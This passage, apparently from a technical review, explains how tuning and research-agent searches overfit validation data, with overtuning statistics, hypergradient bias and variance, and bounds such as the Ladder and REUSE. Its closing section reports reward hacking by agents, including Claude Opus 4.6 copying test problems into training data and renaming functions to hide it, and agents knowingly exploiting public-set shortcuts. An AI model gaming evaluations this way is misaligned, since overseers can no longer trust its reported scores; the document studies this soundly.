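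Any search that builds new candidates from what scored well before can unintentionally do a milder version of this. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes the same risk for research agents, which may fit the particular examples in the validation set without explicitly trying to.

The size of the bias also depends on how many candidates were compared, and published counts are often too low. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) discusses people who try several ways of filling in missing values or transforming their data and keep whichever works best. Many don't realise that this is a form of tuning, so they neither report it nor allow for it when they evaluate the model. Someone who tries 20 such variants by hand has picked the best of 20 candidates, even if they do no other tuning.

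### Overtuning

A score that is too high doesn't always mean that the search made a bad choice. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, therefore measure two things. Meta-overfitting is the incumbent's true error minus its validation error. Overtuning is the incumbent's true error minus the lowest true error of any incumbent so far, including itself. An example with three successive incumbents shows the difference:

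| Incumbent | Validation error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Second | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| Third | 10.5% | 12.0% |

At the end, meta-overfitting is 1.5 points and overtuning is 0.5 points, because the search would have done better stopping at the second incumbent. Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest true improvement by any incumbent, here 1 point, to get a relative overtuning of 0.5, which means the search lost half of what it had gained. They call values above 1 severe, and in those cases the final choice is worse than the default. In the earlier example with equally good candidates, meta-overfitting is large and overtuning is zero.

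Schneider and colleagues calculated relative overtuning for runs from seven published collections of tuning experiments, all based on random search or a fixed grid. Relative overtuning was zero in about 60% of the runs, below 0.1 in 70%, and severe in about 10%. The results varied widely between collections. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs were overtuned, and over 15% severely so.

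These percentages exclude about 38.5% of all runs, in which no incumbent improved on the default's test score by more than 0.001. Relative overtuning is unstable or undefined for such runs because it involves dividing by a number at or near zero. But the excluded runs would include any in which the default was the best choice and the search moved away from it, so the 10% may miss some of the worst failures. The percentages may also overstate mild overtuning, because the researchers estimated true error from finite test sets, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low.

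To find out what makes overtuning more likely, Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 runs of random search, each with 500 trials, on ten classification problems. Their statistical model gives these approximate changes in the odds of any overtuning:

| Change | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| CatBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) instead of a regularised linear model | 5.0 |
| A neural network instead of a regularised linear model | 3.3 |
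| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times instead of one validation set | 0.62 |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.53 |

Flexible models, small datasets and a single validation split make overtuning more likely. Longer searches do too, but the odds level off after roughly three-quarters of the 500 trials. Overtuning was slightly more common with log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, than with accuracy, but it was typically less than half as large.

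Adaptive search was not clearly worse than random search. In a comparison with 250 trials per run, two Bayesian optimisers overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by about a quarter less when they did. One of them also chose settings whose test error was closer to the lowest among those it had tried than random search did. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the surrogate model may smooth out some of the noise in individual scores.

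A 2025 study by Schröder and colleagues compared random search with Bayesian optimisation on 64 datasets. Larger validation sets reduced the part of the gap between validation and test performance caused by choosing the configuration with the best score, but the part caused by the optimiser adapting to earlier scores could persist. Bayesian optimisation had the larger gap but slightly better test performance, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who wants a good model but not for someone who plans to report the validation score.

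Repeated cross-validation is the best-supported remedy, though it multiplies the number of training runs. Stopping the search early helped only a little, perhaps because it can also prevent the search from finding better settings. Drawing a new train-validation split for every trial made overtuning slightly worse overall. But when each trial used a single validation set and was scored by how well the model ranked positive examples above negative ones, new splits reduced overtuning and led to better choices. They also widened the gap between validation and test scores in that case, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the worse method.

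### The luck of the split in a hypergradient

A search that follows hypergradients doesn't pick the best of many scores, but it can still overfit, because the slope it follows depends on the split. *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* divides the average squared error of an estimated hypergradient into two parts:

error = variance + bias².

The bias is the difference between the estimated hypergradient, averaged over all possible training and validation sets, and the true one. Stopping the inner training early is one cause of bias. The variance measures how much the estimate changes from one split to another. Most convergence theory deals only with the bias.

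In the single-weight example from earlier, full training ends at θ = 2/(1 + λ), and the validation loss is lowest at θ = 1. Suppose that 1 is only the average target, and that any given validation set puts it at either 0.8 or 1.2, with equal probability. At λ = 0 the estimates are:

| Inner training | Target 0.8 | Target 1.2 | Average | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps, unrolled | −0.95 | −0.55 | −0.75 | 1.56 | 0.04 |
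| To convergence | −2.4 | −1.6 | −2 | 0 | 0.16 |

Training to convergence removes the bias entirely but quadruples the variance, because the validation target has more influence on the estimate.

The best λ for new data is 1, but an outer loop that keeps one split throughout settles at 1.5 when the target is 0.8 and at about 0.67 when the target is 1.2. Both searches end with a hypergradient of exactly zero, so they would satisfy any of the convergence theorems. The noise from random training batches tends to cancel over many steps, but a fixed split pushes λ in the same wrong direction at every step, so a longer search only brings λ closer to the wrong value.

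The proposed remedy is to average the hypergradient over several random splits, as cross-validation averages scores. In the example, averaging the two estimates gives −2, and the search would settle at λ = 1. Averaging over real splits helps less, because they all divide the same examples and so their errors are related. If the full set of examples is unrepresentative, dividing it differently won't help. Averaging over ten splits also requires ten inner training runs per outer step, so the paper adds an online version that needs less computation. The paper reports better hypergradient estimates in three tasks: tuning regularisation, learning to discount mislabelled examples, and learning new tasks from a few examples.

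### Evidence from research agents

Research agents often have an additional problem, because they choose their own validation splits and calculate their own scores. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using an agent system developed mainly at Meta and 30 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate models. Earlier work had found that agents would win 9 to 13 percentage points more medals if they could submit the solution with the best test score instead of the best validation score. It had also found that performance got worse when a search ran too long, which researchers attributed to overfitting.

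AIRA2 fixes the data split before the search begins. Agents train on 80% of the labelled examples. A separate program scores their solutions on another 10% and reports only the score, so the agents never see those labels. The last 10% plays no part in the search and determines only which solution to submit. The table gives the average percentile rank on the competition leaderboards, with standard errors of about four points:

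| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and hidden | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Run by the agents themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

With fixed, hidden evaluation, the system kept improving for three days. Without it, two extra days of computing brought no gain.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then checked whether the system had overfitted the 10% that guided the search. Choosing the final solution using those examples worked almost as well as using the untouched 10%, and test performance rose throughout the search in both cases. They conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy and inconsistent evaluation, not from fitting particular examples. Bugs contributed to the noise, since an error in an agent's evaluation code could produce a perfect validation score, and the search would then keep that solution permanently.

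The evidence supports this conclusion for searches of this length. But noise and overfitting overlap, since choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if no candidate has fitted the validation data. A fixed split helps partly because it scores all candidates on the same examples. When every agent draws its own split, a mediocre solution can win by getting easy examples. The researchers warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

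Even with the better evaluation, AIRA2 finished about four percentile points below an oracle that always submitted the solution with the best test score. This gap somewhat overstates what the system lost, because an oracle that selects by test score also benefits from luck on the test data.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured the same kind of gap in different types of search, with the same language model and a 24-hour limit. When separate sessions each started from scratch and the harness submitted the solution with the best self-reported score, the result was 6.8 percentile points below the oracle's. A single 24-hour session was only 1.9 points below, probably because it reused its own validation code, which made its scores comparable, whereas the separate sessions each wrote their own.

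In another experiment, on 14 competitions, the researchers ran several long sessions at once on the same machine:

| Set-up | Submitted solution | Oracle's choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| Three parallel sessions | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three parallel sessions that exchange messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

Running three sessions produced better solutions, but about half of the improvement disappeared when the harness had to choose between them. The confidence intervals overlap for most of these comparisons, so the ordering is less certain than it appears from the figures. Still, Brilliantov and colleagues show that a search can find a better solution but fail to submit it, so more candidates help only if the scores are good enough to tell them apart.

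The clearest case of overfitting by an agent comes from *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI agents that operate a desktop computer. Because these agents are expensive to test, the researchers asked a coding agent to find a way of choosing 32 of 107 tasks that would predict a model's score on the full set. The coding agent had the results of six models. A program fitted each method it proposed to five of the models and measured the prediction error on the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. The coding agent saw the average error and revised its method. The researchers kept a seventh model's results out of the search.

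Over 34 candidate methods, the search reduced the validation error from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error that mattered was the one on the seventh model, which the search could not measure. That error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

Leaving out one model at a time did not prevent this, because every model took its turn as the validation data and the agent could adjust its method to all six results. Although the dataset covered 107 tasks, it effectively had only six examples, because the aim was to predict scores for new models. The agent could also change both the choice of tasks and the prediction formula. A test on a single new model can't show how the methods would do on average, but it does show that a validation error of 0.01 was no guide to performance on a new model. The final method was only 0.10 points worse than the first on the seventh model, so the main harm was wasted effort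 and a very misleading score.

### Why famous benchmarks have held up

If repeated scoring on the same data were always this damaging, the standard benchmarks should have become useless years ago. Researchers have compared thousands of image classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures, and each new design builds on earlier ones that scored well. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this had led to overfitting by running existing classifiers on new test images, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible.

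Accuracy on the new ImageNet test fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the classifiers stayed in nearly the same order, and improvements on the old images corresponded to even larger improvements on the new ones. If classifier developers had been fitting the old test set, the most recent gains should have shrunk or disappeared on the new images. The researchers who built the new test concluded that its images were probably slightly harder, and that adaptive reuse of the old test set was not the main cause of the drop.

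A difference between two test scores is therefore not proof of overfitting. *FML-bench* (2026), a study of research agents, partly allows for this by comparing an agent's improvement on the validation data with its improvement on the test data, instead of comparing raw scores. A positive difference suggests overfitting, while a negative one suggests the test data is harder.

Kaggle competitions provide a second check. Entrants can submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public part of the test data, but the final ranking uses a private part. In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and private scores across many competitions and, as Schneider and colleagues report, found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

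The arithmetic of picking the best of many classifiers helps explain these results. The standard ImageNet comparison uses 50,000 images, so a classifier with 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Even the best of 1,000 independent, equally good classifiers would score only about 0.6 points too high, and real classifiers make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the excess further. Nobody could have predicted from this arithmetic, however, that years of adaptive work would overfit so much less than worst cases such as the majority vote of random guesses. One possible explanation is that ordinary research produces models that are simple to describe, which *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tests directly.

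These studies are good evidence that reusing validation data doesn't always ruin it, but weaker evidence about an agent that runs hundreds of experiments a day on a small dataset. The coding agent in the desktop experiment overfitted six examples within 34 attempts, while thousands of researchers hardly overfitted 50,000 images. AIRA2 falls between these cases, and its searches ran for three days without measurable harm from reusing the search data. The amount of independent validation data seems to matter more than whether a person or a language model does the tuning.

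### Stacked loops need more data

Data gives a fair score at one level of a nested loop only until the level above uses that score to make a choice. In AIDE², for example, the private grade is a fair test of a single agent, but the outer loop used it to choose among 99 rewrites. The choice of agent therefore depends on the private labels, even though no agent ever saw them.

If the private grade had a standard error of 0.01, the best of 99 equally good, independent rewrites would appear about 0.025 better than it was. The actual rise was 0.075, so luck of that size would explain about a third of it. Srikanth and colleagues average several runs of each agent, which reduces the effect of luck in individual runs but not of luck in the choice of tasks, because every run uses the same tasks. Measuring how much the choice of tasks contributed requires new ones, such as those in the external benchmarks.

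The same thing happens again with every level that somebody adds:

| Level | What it chooses | Data it uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights | Training data |
| Research agent | The solution to submit | Public validation data |
| Outer loop | The agent's harness | Private validation data |
| Comparison of outer loops | The program that rewrites harnesses | A further set of tasks |
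| Final report | Nothing | A holdout that no level has used |

Srikanth and colleagues propose a rule of the fourth kind, under which an improved agent should take over the rewriting only if it does that job better than the agent it replaces. If the same private grades were used to choose both the harness and the agent that writes it, the final grade would be even less trustworthy.

Giving each level fresh data means dividing a limited supply. If a developer has 10,000 evaluation examples and uses them all for one purpose, they measure an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of 0.3 points. If the developer divides them equally between four levels, the standard error for each set of 2,500 is 0.6 points, which makes selection less reliable at every level. AIRA2 sets aside 20% of its labelled data for search and selection. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque in which setting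 aside a separate selection set made the final models worse because it left less data for tuning.

Validating the higher levels usually requires new tasks as well as new examples. If an outer loop tunes a model for one task, fresh examples from that task can be enough, but a loop that designs a research agent has to be tested on tasks the agent wasn't designed around. More examples from the old tasks don't show how well the agent handles new ones. Good research tasks are scarce, and each score requires a full agent run, so the highest levels tend to have the least data for their choices.

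## Can the gap between validation score and true performance be bounded?

A limit on how much information the search gets from its validation data also bounds the gap between validation score and true performance. The simplest bound depends on how many different sequences of feedback the search could receive from that data. It makes no assumption about how the search works, so it applies to a language model that rewrites code as well as to a grid search.

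### Counting the possible messages

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, bounds the probability of a large gap for a single model fixed before the validation data was collected. It applies when the model's loss on each example lies between 0 and 1 (for instance, 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer) and the n validation examples are independent draws from the population that matters. The probability that the validation loss differs from the true loss by more than ε is then at most 2exp(−2nε²). With 5,000 examples, the probability of a gap of more than 2 percentage points is at most 3.7%.

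Now take M such models. The chance that at least one of them has a gap above ε is no more than the sum of the separate chances, 2M·exp(−2nε²). Statisticians call this step the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all M gaps are no larger than this.

A search that adapts to its scores doesn't fix its models in advance, but the bound still applies if the validation data can influence the search only through one of M possible messages. With everything else held constant, including the training data, the code and the random seeds, each message leads to one final model. In principle, someone could run the search once for each message and list the M resulting models before collecting any validation data. The real search ends with a model on that list, and the bound holds for the whole list.

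Because M is inside a logarithm, extra messages raise the bound only slightly at first. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.9 points for one message, 3.3 points for a thousand and 4.2 points for a million.

The form of the feedback makes a large difference, as *VERSE* (2026), a paper on automatic harness design, works out for tasks that an agent either passes or fails. The last column below applies the formula above to 1,000 validation tasks and 20 rounds, with δ = 0.05:

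| Feedback after each round | Added to ln M per round | Bound after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the score improved | ln 2 = 0.69 | 9.4 points |
| The score | ln 1,001 = 6.9 | 27 points |
| Which tasks changed from pass to fail or back | up to 1,000 × ln 3 = 1,099 | none (over 100 points) |

Letting the search read full records of its validation runs would cost far more again.

### What full scores can give away

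With full numerical scores, the bound grows roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of queries. An actual search can overfit at this rate. The majority vote of random guesses, described earlier, is an example. With 5,000 yes-or-no validation labels and a true accuracy of 50%, it gives these validation scores:

| Scores seen | Best single set of guesses | Majority vote built from the scores |
|---|---|---|
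| 50 | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| 500 | 52.1% | 60.0% |
| 5,000 | 52.6% | 78.8% |

The middle column grows only as √(ln k/n), because nobody used earlier scores to design later guesses.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, prove the faster rate for a similar vote and test it on a simulated competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. Scores were rounded to five decimal places, as on Kaggle at the time. The final entry scored much better than chance on those 4,000 labels but stayed at chance on the other 8,000. To interfere with the attack, scores would have to be rounded to steps of about 1/√n or more, which is 1.6 percentage points for n = 4,000.

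Adding noise to the scores, or answering in other more sophisticated ways, can help, but only up to a point. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) proves that no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² adaptively chosen questions from n examples, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. For data with a very large number of dimensions, the paper proves the limit without that assumption, even for methods with unlimited computing power. The questioner in the proof knows the population and deliberately reconstructs the sample. A search with a few hundred experiments is far below the limit, which is about 25 million questions for 5,000 examples.

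Cutting each answer to one bit isn't enough on its own, because the majority vote uses only whether each set of guesses scored above or below 50%. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves more generally that if candidate programs can recognise groups of validation examples and treat them differently, k one-bit comparisons can inflate the score by an amount proportional to √(k/n). The upper bound grows at the same rate, so no better analysis could remove this growth.

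### The ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's solution was to limit how often a leaderboard reveals new information. Their leaderboard, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the published score can improve only a limited number of times. The worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions rather than with the square root of that number. When Blum and Hardt applied a variant to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed.

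*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu) simplifies the mechanism so that it returns one bit to the agent, indicating whether its model beat the best so far. The search stops after a fixed number of queries or improvements, whichever comes first. Most answers are "no" because each model is compared with the running best. Fifty sets of random guesses would set a new best about 4.5 times on average.

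The model at the j-th improvement therefore depends on the validation data only through the positions of the first j improvements. The first of the T queries always counts as an improvement, and the other j − 1 improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining T − 1 queries, so there are C(T − 1, j − 1) possible sets of positions.

Suppose the limits are 50 queries and 7 improvements, with 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05. Dividing δ equally between the seven improvements leaves about 0.0071 for each. At the first, only one history is possible, and the bound is √(ln(2/0.0071)/10,000), or 2.4 points. At the seventh there are C(49, 6) = 13,983,816 histories, and the bound is 4.7 points:

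| Improvement | Possible histories | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

With 95% probability, all seven bounds hold simultaneously. Dividing the 5,000 examples into 50 fresh sets of 100, one per query, would give a bound of 19.5 points, so reusing the whole set is much better. A single final check on 5,000 untouched examples would give an even tighter bound of 1.9 points.

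This theorem applies to the agent's own models, however the agent chose them, but only if people set the limits before the run. If they pick the limits that make the bound look best after seeing the results, the guarantee no longer holds.

For classification, Bertran and colleagues tighten the bound with an inequality that accounts for accuracy varying less when it is near 100%. On CIFAR-10, where the final model reached 93.9% on 5,000 validation images, this narrows the interval from 4.7 points either side of that score to 2.5 points below it and 2.0 points above it.

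These widths are still large compared with the gains most searches produce. Under the simpler bound, the intervals for the first and seventh models overlap unless their scores differ by more than 7.1 points. Separating the intervals of two models one point apart would take about 250,000 examples.

### Certifying each accepted change

Comparing two models on the same examples takes much less data than estimating each one's accuracy separately. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) bases a procedure called REUSE on this idea. REUSE compares an incumbent model with a candidate, using only the examples that exactly one of them gets right. If the two are equally good, each should win about half of these examples, and the candidate would win at least 40 out of 50 about once in 80,000 attempts.

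The search receives feedback only on which candidate, if any, replaced the incumbent. REUSE counts every possible history of these decisions and divides the permitted probability of error among them. Its theorem guarantees, with a probability chosen in advance, that every replacement in the run improves performance on the population.

Later improvements have to be larger for REUSE to detect them. Suppose each candidate disagrees with the incumbent on 10% of examples, and the search tests eight candidates per round on the same 2,000 examples. By the paper's approximate formula with a 5% error limit, the smallest gain REUSE can reliably detect is about 2.7 points in the first round and about 6 points in round 100, after three replacements. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, a rule must use stricter tests of this kind to withstand every possible search.

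They tested REUSE with a small Qwen model that proposed changes to a program for classifying forest cover. Each search lasted 200 rounds, and they ran 30 searches for each evaluation set size. With 2,000 evaluation examples, a rule that always accepted the best-scoring improvement made 75 replacements that brought no gain on 50,000 held-out examples, about 19% of its replacements. REUSE made none. The final models were about equally good, with gains of 7.04 and 7.02 points. The false replacements did little lasting harm here, so the main benefit of REUSE was that every change it accepted was a real improvement.

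A standard correction, which divides the permitted error equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons, also made no false replacements, even though its guarantee doesn't cover adaptive reuse. So the experiment doesn't show that the extra protection was necessary. But the standard correction gained only 2.35 points with 2,000 examples, probably because it is too strict in the early rounds, when large improvements are available. With 10,000 examples, the difference nearly disappeared (6.90 against 7.19).

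### How much information research agents use

The theorems cover the worst case, but Bertran and colleagues also measured how much validation information research agents need in practice. Agents running on Claude Opus worked on eight datasets, including census records, film reviews, photographs and text for training a language model.

In the first experiment, agents that received only the ladder's one-bit answers did as well on the holdout as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. The theorem applies to five of them, all classification tasks, where validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, well inside the bounds. The finding that agents lose nothing without full scores is empirical and rests on three runs per condition for each dataset, all with the same language model.

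The second experiment limited the information that came out of the search. An agent called the explorer searched with full scores. Whenever it found a new best model, another agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from this summary and the training data, without seeing the explorer's code or the validation data. It succeeded at 38 of 41 checkpoints, and doubling the limit to 64 tokens gave the same total. Fresh agents given an empty summary matched only the explorer's first model, so the summaries contained useful information. Fresh agents could reproduce one language-model recipe from a 16-token summary but not from an 8-token one.

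A reproduction counted as successful if its validation result was at most 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms. If the explorer reached 94% accuracy, a reproduction at 89.3% would pass, so the test could miss several percentage points of overfitting.

The mathematical guarantee is also weaker here than for the ladder. It covers the fresh agent's model and only indirectly supports the explorer's. 32 tokens also allow so many possible messages that, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the bound is about 20 points. Most of those messages would be nonsense, so giving more weight to plausible ones would tighten the bound, but Bertran and colleagues regard the choice of weights as an open question. The small number of tokens is therefore evidence that good strategies are simple, but it doesn't prove that the explorer's scores were accurate.

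If this explanation is right, compression should remove gains from overfitting. To test this, the researchers gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. They also shrank several validation sets, including CIFAR-10's, which they cut to 200 images. The explorers soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was over 10% better than the holdout result in relative terms.

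Fresh agents with 128-token summaries couldn't reproduce any of these 38 results. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, so treating failure to reproduce as a sign of overfitting would have given six false alarms. This is strong evidence that the method detects blatant overfitting, but the experiment didn't test it on a search that had gained a point or two through many small, innocent choices.

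### Stability bounds for hypergradients

Counting messages doesn't work for a search that follows hypergradients, because each step passes a long list of precise numbers from the validation data to the outer loop. In *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021) instead measure how much the result depends on any one validation example. A tuning method is β-stable if replacing one validation example changes the final model's average loss on any given example by at most β. The average gap between validation loss and true loss is then at most β.

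We can see why by swapping one validation example for a fresh one and running the search again. On average, the new model's loss on the fresh example equals the old model's loss on the validation example, because each example was used in the search that produced the model. The average gap is therefore the average difference between the two models' losses on the fresh example, which is at most β.

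For instance, suppose the outer loop picks a single number as its prediction for every example, to minimise the average squared error on 100 validation targets between 0 and 1. The best choice is the mean of the targets. Replacing one target moves the mean by at most 0.01, which changes the squared error on any example by at most 0.02. The average gap therefore can't exceed 0.02, and calculating it directly gives a tighter bound of 0.005.

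Bao and colleagues prove a bound on this gap for an outer loop that takes T steps, each using a randomly chosen validation example. The bound grows roughly as T^κ/m, where m is the number of validation examples and κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the smoothness of the loss and the step size. Doubling the validation data halves the bound, and if κ is 0.5, taking a hundred times as many steps makes it ten times as large.

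The number of inner steps K can matter far more, because in the worst case the bound grows exponentially with K. If the inner step size times the largest curvature is 0.1, the exponential factor after 100 inner steps is 1.1²⁰⁰, or nearly 200 million, which makes the bound useless for any realistic dataset. If the training loss is convex, the bound grows only as K², and if it is strongly convex, the bound doesn't grow with K at all. As with the convergence theorems, the useful results apply to problems much simpler than training a deep network.

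Several other assumptions limit the theorem's use in an audit. The loss has to be bounded and smooth, and validation and test examples must come from the same distribution. The t-th outer step can be no larger than c/t for some constant c, which Bao and colleagues acknowledge differs from normal practice. After 1,000 steps, the step sizes add up to at most about 7.5c, compared with 1,000c for a search that keeps its step size constant at c. The bound also covers only the average gap over many datasets and runs, in which positive and negative gaps can cancel out, so a particular run could have a much larger gap.

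Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022) extends the analysis from hyperparameter tuning to bilevel problems in general. *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* removes the requirement to restart inner training before every outer step, so its results can apply to warm starts. *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* combines stability with the error in the hypergradient to bound how far the final model falls short of the best possible one.

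Bao and colleagues also give a bound for using m validation examples to choose the best of T settings fixed in advance. For losses between 0 and 1, the average gap is at most √(ln T / (2m)), which is about 0.026 for 1,000 settings and 5,000 examples. This bound grows much more slowly with T than the hypergradient bound, but it also shrinks more slowly as m increases.

Their experiments fit the difference in T. In a handwritten-character task, they used 100 validation images to tune about 200,000 meta-parameters. With many inner and outer steps, the hypergradient search kept lowering the validation loss while the test loss rose. Random search didn't overfit even after 10,000 settings, but it hardly reduced the validation loss either. Penalising large meta-parameters or large model weights usually reduced the overfitting, as the theory predicts.

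### Where the guarantees stop

A bound based on counting messages holds only if the count includes every route from the validation data to the search, and pretraining can be one of those routes. If the validation examples were in a language model's pretraining data, the list of possible final models already depends on them, and the ladder's guarantee fails however little feedback the ladder gives. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely in their experiments, because the agents improved gradually and very short summaries stopped working. They also banned pretrained image models on ImageNet. But they accept that such observations can't rule out this kind of leak, and recommend testing on data collected after the language model's training ended.

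An agent can also import validation data. In the system described in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), agents can add external datasets, which could contain the evaluation molecules or near copies of them, so the harness filters all imported data.

Running several searches on the same data opens more channels. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyses a competitor with several accounts on a Ladder leaderboard and finds that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Research agents that share results have the same effect. If ten agents each have their own one-bit ladder with the limits used above, the final bound rises from 4.7 points to about 13. A developer who reads the full scores and rewrites the agents' instructions adds another channel.

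Even if the search is perfectly controlled, the bound holds only for the population that the validation examples came from. If a share q of the cases in use comes from elsewhere, the gap between validation loss and true loss can exceed the bound by up to q, and q can't be estimated from the validation data. For example, accuracy on the newly collected ImageNet pictures dropped by more than twice the ladder's 4.7 points.

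Gallego found larger failures in programs that language models had optimised to run fast on a graphics chip. Of 53 programs that were faster in the configurations the search measured, 16 did not keep the gain in a configuration it hadn't measured. One ran eight times as fast as the original in the measured cases but 10% slower in the new configuration. Another was 36 times as fast but gave wrong answers in the new configuration. The message-counting bound could not have ruled out these failures because, by Gallego's calculation, with ten rounds and only three configurations it is wider than the entire range of possible scores, even with one-bit feedback. The numerical feedback in these searches made it about 15 times as wide as that range.

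The bounds also apply only to the measured loss. A guarantee about accuracy doesn't show whether a model reveals private data or works badly for a small group of users. Measuring more behaviours loosens the bound only slightly if the search gets no feedback about them. Using ten measures instead of one multiplies the number of possible errors by ten, which raises the ladder's 4.7 points to 4.9. REUSE currently certifies a single score, and Sun and colleagues leave the joint control of safety and cost to future work.

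Rare failures are harder to bound, even when someone measures them. Suppose the model at the seventh improvement makes no dangerous errors on the 5,000 validation examples. The sharper version of the ladder bound guarantees only that its rate of dangerous errors is below about 0.44%, or 1 in 230. A model that makes such an error once in a thousand uses would satisfy that guarantee.

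## Does the outer search reward exploiting the score?

An outer loop keeps whatever scores best, even if the score is wrong. The previous sections dealt with one cause of wrong scores, luck with the validation examples. There are two others, and fresh examples may not expose either of them.

An outer loop that tunes a news recommender might score it by how often it predicts which article a reader will click. The chosen settings may happen to suit the clicks in the validation data. This is overfitting by chance, and fresh clicks would reveal it. Or the scoring code may skip every case in which the recommender returns no prediction, so a version that returns none on hard cases scores well. This is reward hacking, and fresh clicks wouldn't reveal it if the same code scored them. Finally, the recommender may drive away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. Its high score on the remaining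 readers is then accurate, but it rose because the other readers left.

Reward hacking takes several forms, such as memorising visible tests or tampering with a timer. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining them into one rate, and the percentages below measure different things.

### Why an exploit survives selection

The outer loop can keep an exploit that nobody intended. Suppose one edit in a thousand exploits a flaw in the scoring by chance. A search of 700 edits, the length of Karpathy's test, has about an even chance of including one. If that edit raises the score by more than any legitimate edit can, the loop keeps it, and every later edit starts from the exploiting code.

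*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has a real example of an exploit that looks like an accident. Agents had ten hours on one graphics card to improve a small language model's score on a particular benchmark. One benchmark, BFCL, stores its evaluation data in a subset labelled "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained the model on this subset, apparently mistaking it for training data. A loop that selected models only by score would have kept the result.

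Other cases were harder to excuse. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. A language model checked the runs and flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 for using test data, the most of any agent. Opus 4.6 also had the highest average score, and Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding exploits. But the pattern is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest average (21.6% against 23.2%) and none of its runs were flagged.

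### How often agents take a shortcut

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a loop much like autoresearch. An agent repeatedly edits a script to improve its score on a public test set, while the researchers keep a second test set hidden. Each of the three tasks contains a shortcut that works only on the public set. In one task, the same users or devices appear in the training and public data, so an agent can look up a user's past values instead of predicting new ones. This doesn't work on the hidden set because it contains only new users.

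Across seven agents, 57.1% of the final solutions relied on a shortcut, according to two language-model judges. A warning against such shortcuts, included in half of the runs, lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The effect varied a lot between models. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8, though that rise may be noise.

The runs with the warning are the better evidence. Without the warning, agents were told only to improve the public score, and looking up a user's past values is good practice if the model will serve the same users later. Most agents did seem to know they were taking a shortcut. In the runs that both judges counted as hacking, six of the seven agents usually named the shortcut or questioned the method.

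The type of outer search seems to matter less than one might expect. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but the hidden tests combined those features. For a database, a visible test might check sorting or grouping, and a hidden one might require both.

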